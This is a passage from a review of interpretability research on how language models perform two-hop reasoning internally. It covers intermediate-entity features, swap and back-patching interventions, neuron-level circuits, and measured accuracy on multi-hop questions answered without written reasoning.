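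| Layers covered | Residual stream at the middle layer | MLP computation in all layers, with attention frozen |
| Kind of feature | Sparse autoencoder features, taken singly | CLT features, grouped by hand |
| Links between features | Not measured | Linear effects in the replacement model |
| Causal test | Ablation of single features | Inhibition of groups and five swaps |
| Shortcut detection | None | Direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin", of unknown importance in Haiku |
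| Selection of examples | Hand-picked; success rate not reported | Hand-picked; useful graphs for about a quarter of all prompts tried |

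## Tests on many questions and on other models

Anthropic's researchers picked the Bryant and Dallas prompts by hand and tested them on models that outsiders cannot inspect. Other groups have since looked for intermediate entities on much larger sets of questions, using models whose weights anyone can download.

### Two large studies from 2024

Yang and colleagues tested three of Meta's LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. For the first hop, they measured how strongly the residual stream at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" favoured the first token of "Stevie Wonder", then repeated the measurement with "Thriller", which has a different singer. In about 70% of such comparisons, the original phrase gave the stronger signal for the entity it described, where chance would give 50%.

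For the second hop, they artificially strengthened this signal and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", which it did in about 60% of cases. Both tests succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But if the tests were independent, with success rates of 70% and 60%, both would succeed 42% of the time, so the combined figure is little evidence that the model uses the result of the first hop in the second.

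Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of question. For up to 23% of the types, the evidence for two-step reasoning appeared in more than 80% of prompts. Larger models did clearly better on the first hop but not on the second.

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues asked why the second hop fails. They built 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and tested six LLaMA and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model could still answer with part of it missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use a stricter filter that excludes questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in the training data.

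Biran's group compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong despite knowing both facts, using sets of 172 to 656 questions. To read an entity from the residual stream, they copied a vector into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. They took the vector from the end of the phrase that describes the intermediate entity, such as "the performer of Imagine" for John Lennon. This method recovered the intermediate entity in 41% to 78% of cases. The rates were often similar for right and wrong answers. In LLaMA 3 8B, for example, both were 46%.

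The intermediate entity usually appeared in early layers, and the final answer appeared later, at the last token. On questions that the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the entity appeared at about layer 8 on average and the answer at about layer 17. Biran and colleagues therefore suspected that the model fails some questions because the intermediate entity appears too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second hop.

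They tested this by taking a vector from a later layer, inserting it at an earlier layer and running the model on from there. This "back-patching" corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and token position. An answer counted as corrected if any one pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. The result shows that many failures can be corrected, but a practical method would have to choose the layers without knowing the answer.

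### Finding the intermediate entity in 100 graphs

Researchers can spend an hour or two grouping the features of a single attribution graph by hand, so large samples take a lot of time. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model, GPT-5 mini, instead. The model describes each feature based on five texts that activate the feature and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then uses the descriptions to group the features into supernodes. Annotating a small graph this way costs about five cents.

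They applied the method to Google's Gemma-2-2B, using 100 questions about capitals, 50 involving US states and 50 involving other countries. The graphs used a separate transcoder for each layer and kept only the 40 to 80 most influential features. In 97 graphs, the method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country. Of the other three, two contained suitable features that GPT-5 mini had not grouped, and one had no such features after pruning.

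GPT-5 mini's prompt also included the question and Gemma's top three predictions, so it could have inferred from them which state to look for. It was instructed to name groups using only the feature descriptions, which reduces this risk. Repeating the grouping without the question in the prompt would be a stronger check.

A supernode for the right state also does not show that the model has selected that state over others. The graph for Wilmington, whose intermediate entity is Delaware, also had supernodes for Philadelphia and New Jersey.

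To test whether the supernodes affected the answer, Patel and colleagues set the supernodes' features to zero or doubled them. Zeroing the features lowered the probability of the correct capital and doubling them raised it, whether or not Gemma had originally answered the question correctly. The researchers did not repeat these interventions on random groups of features, which they used only as a comparison for how easily a language model could match a supernode's description to its features.

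A grouping can score well for interpretability even when it reveals little about the mechanism. In graphs for about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had names that described an arithmetic mechanism, yet a sample of these graphs scored well. The capital questions may suit the method unusually well because their intermediate steps are places with familiar names.

### Swaps against random features

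Birardi and Paulo (2026) provide the missing controls in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They also used Gemma-2-2B, but with a cross-layer transcoder, and grouped features by their responses to a few short test prompts. They then ran swap interventions like those on the Dallas prompt for all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states. They counted a swap as a success if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new capital.

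For the first control, they swapped the same number of random features in each layer, excluding any that belonged to a relevant group. For the second, they chose the features with the most influence in the graph, up to the same total influence as the labelled groups. Birardi and Paulo ran the same tests on questions about who wrote a book, who founded a company and what a painter's first name was.

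| Question asks for | Pairs | Labelled features, best variant | Random features | Most influential features | Intermediate entity alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| State capital | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Book's author | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 63.3% |
| Company's founder | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| Painter's first name | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% | 1.1% |

The 72.8% for capitals is inflated because it takes the best of seven variants for each pair and searches for a strength that works. The variants swap the city, the state, the capital or some combination of them. A fairer comparison swaps all three every time and allows the same search for the random features. The labelled features still do far better, succeeding on 43.1% of pairs compared with 0.7% for the random ones.

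The last column is the most relevant to intermediate steps. Activating the features for "Sacramento" can produce that answer without a second hop, but swapping only the state requires the model to find the new capital. This worked for 24.1% of pairs at a fixed strength, compared with 0.2% for random features. Swapping only the book worked much more often, and swapping only the painter almost never worked. Gemma can therefore use an intermediate entity to find a new answer, but its reliability depends heavily on the subject.

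In three of the four subjects, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, although they rarely produced the intended new answer. A fall in the right answer's probability is therefore weak evidence that a group of features represents the right concept. This weakens the evidence from the suppression half of the Gemma test on 100 questions. The doubling half is harder to explain as general disruption, because doubling made the right answer more likely.

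### Whether sparse dictionaries are necessary

All these feature groups come from transcoders, so the intermediate step might partly reflect how a transcoder divides up the model's activity. Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for that step in the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). They estimated each neuron's contribution to the output with a single backward pass, treating the non-linear parts of the model as fixed.

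On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the researchers' threshold for influence. The researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those in Anthropic's graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering each group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "state" features in Haiku also had little effect on the answer.

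Suppressing the two Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states. This fits a two-step mechanism better than the result in Haiku, where suppressing Texas spread the probability over unrelated words. Arora and colleagues also found that steering a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions about capitals.

Sparse dictionaries are thus unnecessary for finding this intermediate step, at least in Llama on capital questions. Using neurons also avoids a dictionary's error terms. But individual neurons can match their group's label only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is associated with words ending in "un".

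Gemma's neurons were harder to sort into named groups, called supernodes, than its transcoder features. When Patel and colleagues reran their 100 questions on the neurons, GPT-5 mini placed only 21.6% of them in supernodes, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For the question about the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a Vermont supernode and the neuron graph did not. Patel and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 intermediate entities the neuron version found, so the two methods cannot be compared on that measure.

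### How well a graph predicts an intervention

Removing a feature can switch others on or off in later layers, and an attribution graph does not include the newly active ones.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this problem in small Pythia models, using autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of top-scoring features at each position. Removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. On the main pair of autoencoders, the graph's predictions of the next layer's feature activity had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Using the predicted scores to choose a new set of active features reduced the error to 0.121.

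However, the correction made predictions of the model's output worse on a test of subject-verb agreement. Li attributes this to the features that switch on or off, which together imply a larger change than the one that occurs in the model. Part of the switching is therefore a product of the autoencoder's selection rule.

These results do not directly apply to the two Anthropic experiments. Li did not test two-hop questions or a cross-layer transcoder. In the one pair of autoencoders that used the ReLU rule, the rule Anthropic used for Claude 3 Sonnet, features crossing zero accounted for only 5% of the change. Anthropic also ran the Bryant ablations on the model itself, so they did not depend on a graph's predictions. For the Dallas graph, the findings give another reason to trust the measured interventions more than the edges.

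### When a model knows both facts and still fails

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found that wrong answers are often the intermediate entity. They gave Llama 2 7B 568 questions about people, phrased like "Mozart's mother's spouse is", and compared the scores of three possible answers. The correct answer, Leopold, ranked highest in 52.3% of cases. The intermediate entity, Maria, ranked highest in 42.4%. Mozart's own wife, Constanze, who is the answer if the first relation is skipped, ranked highest in 5.3%.

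A transformer processes each token without access to later ones, so the model's state at the word "mother" is the same as in the simpler question "Mozart's mother is". Its upper layers already favour "Maria" at that point. In the failed cases, the last position copies this information around layer 28 of 32. The remaining layers raise the score of "Leopold" somewhat, but the copied information raises the score of "Maria" more.

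Yu and colleagues see this as partial support for the idea that the first hop finishes too late. The second hop begins, but the intermediate entity outweighs its result. They modified attention so that lower layers could read from higher ones, which improved accuracy in four language models on five reasoning datasets.

The training data can cause a different kind of failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts. The models saw every individual fact but only some of the two-hop combinations. They learned to answer new combinations if the second fact had served as a second hop in training, but their accuracy stayed near chance if they had seen that fact only by itself.

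In the failed cases, the lower layers still represented the intermediate entity correctly, but the upper layers failed to use it to look up the next fact. For a single fact, the lower layers can find the answer and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output token, so the upper layers never learned to look up those facts from an intermediate entity. Running the same four layers twice, so that the second pass could reuse the lookup learned in the first, let the models succeed on all the types of combination tested.

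*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a similar gap in larger models. After fine-tuning on invented facts, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two of those facts but could combine one with a fact they already knew.

Finding a California feature halfway through a network is thus compatible with a wrong answer as well as a right one.

### Current accuracy without written reasoning

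These internal studies used small or old models, and newer ones do considerably better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium). The model must recall that rubidium's atomic number is 37 and then name the 1937 winner, without writing down any steps. The questions combine facts that rarely occur together, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

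GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. On three-hop questions, Gemini scored 34% and Opus 7%, and no model did much better than chance on four hops. Gemini has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated Gemini's scores. Stronger models have appeared since these tests in January 2026.

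The scores for Gemini and Opus depend on a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. The count carries no useful information but gives the model more token positions for computation. Without it, Gemini's two-hop score fell to 46% and Opus's to 17%. Extra positions do not add layers, so a shortage of layers after the first hop is probably not the only limit on two-hop performance.

In October 2026, Detkov and colleagues reported that three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, scored 37% to 64% on two-hop questions with reasoning switched off. The models could recall every individual fact, yet scored at most 12% on chains of four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with irrelevant chains, all three scored at least 94% on chains of up to three hops. These models are much worse at combining facts from memory than facts given in the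 prompt.

Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and matched each person with someone else born in the same year. When asked for the birth year of one of these other people, no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing.

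These tests measure only answers, so they do not show whether current frontier models represent the intermediate entity as Sonnet appeared to. They do make it unlikely that these models rely entirely on memorized answers, because few texts would link rubidium to a winner of the literature prize.

### Replication of the Bryant experiment

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Bryant experiment. Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet or the three dictionaries, so outside researchers cannot rerun it. The closest published test is one of the 100 questions for Gemma, which asks for the capital of the state containing Los Angeles. It covers the steps from Los Angeles to California to Sacramento but not the step from Bryant to Los Angeles.

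Outside researchers could still give the Bryant prompt to an open model with public transcoders, such as Gemma-2-2B, and run the swap intervention that the 2024 experiment did not include. A positive result would show that another model uses California as an intermediate step in answering the question, but it could not confirm the measurements in Sonnet.
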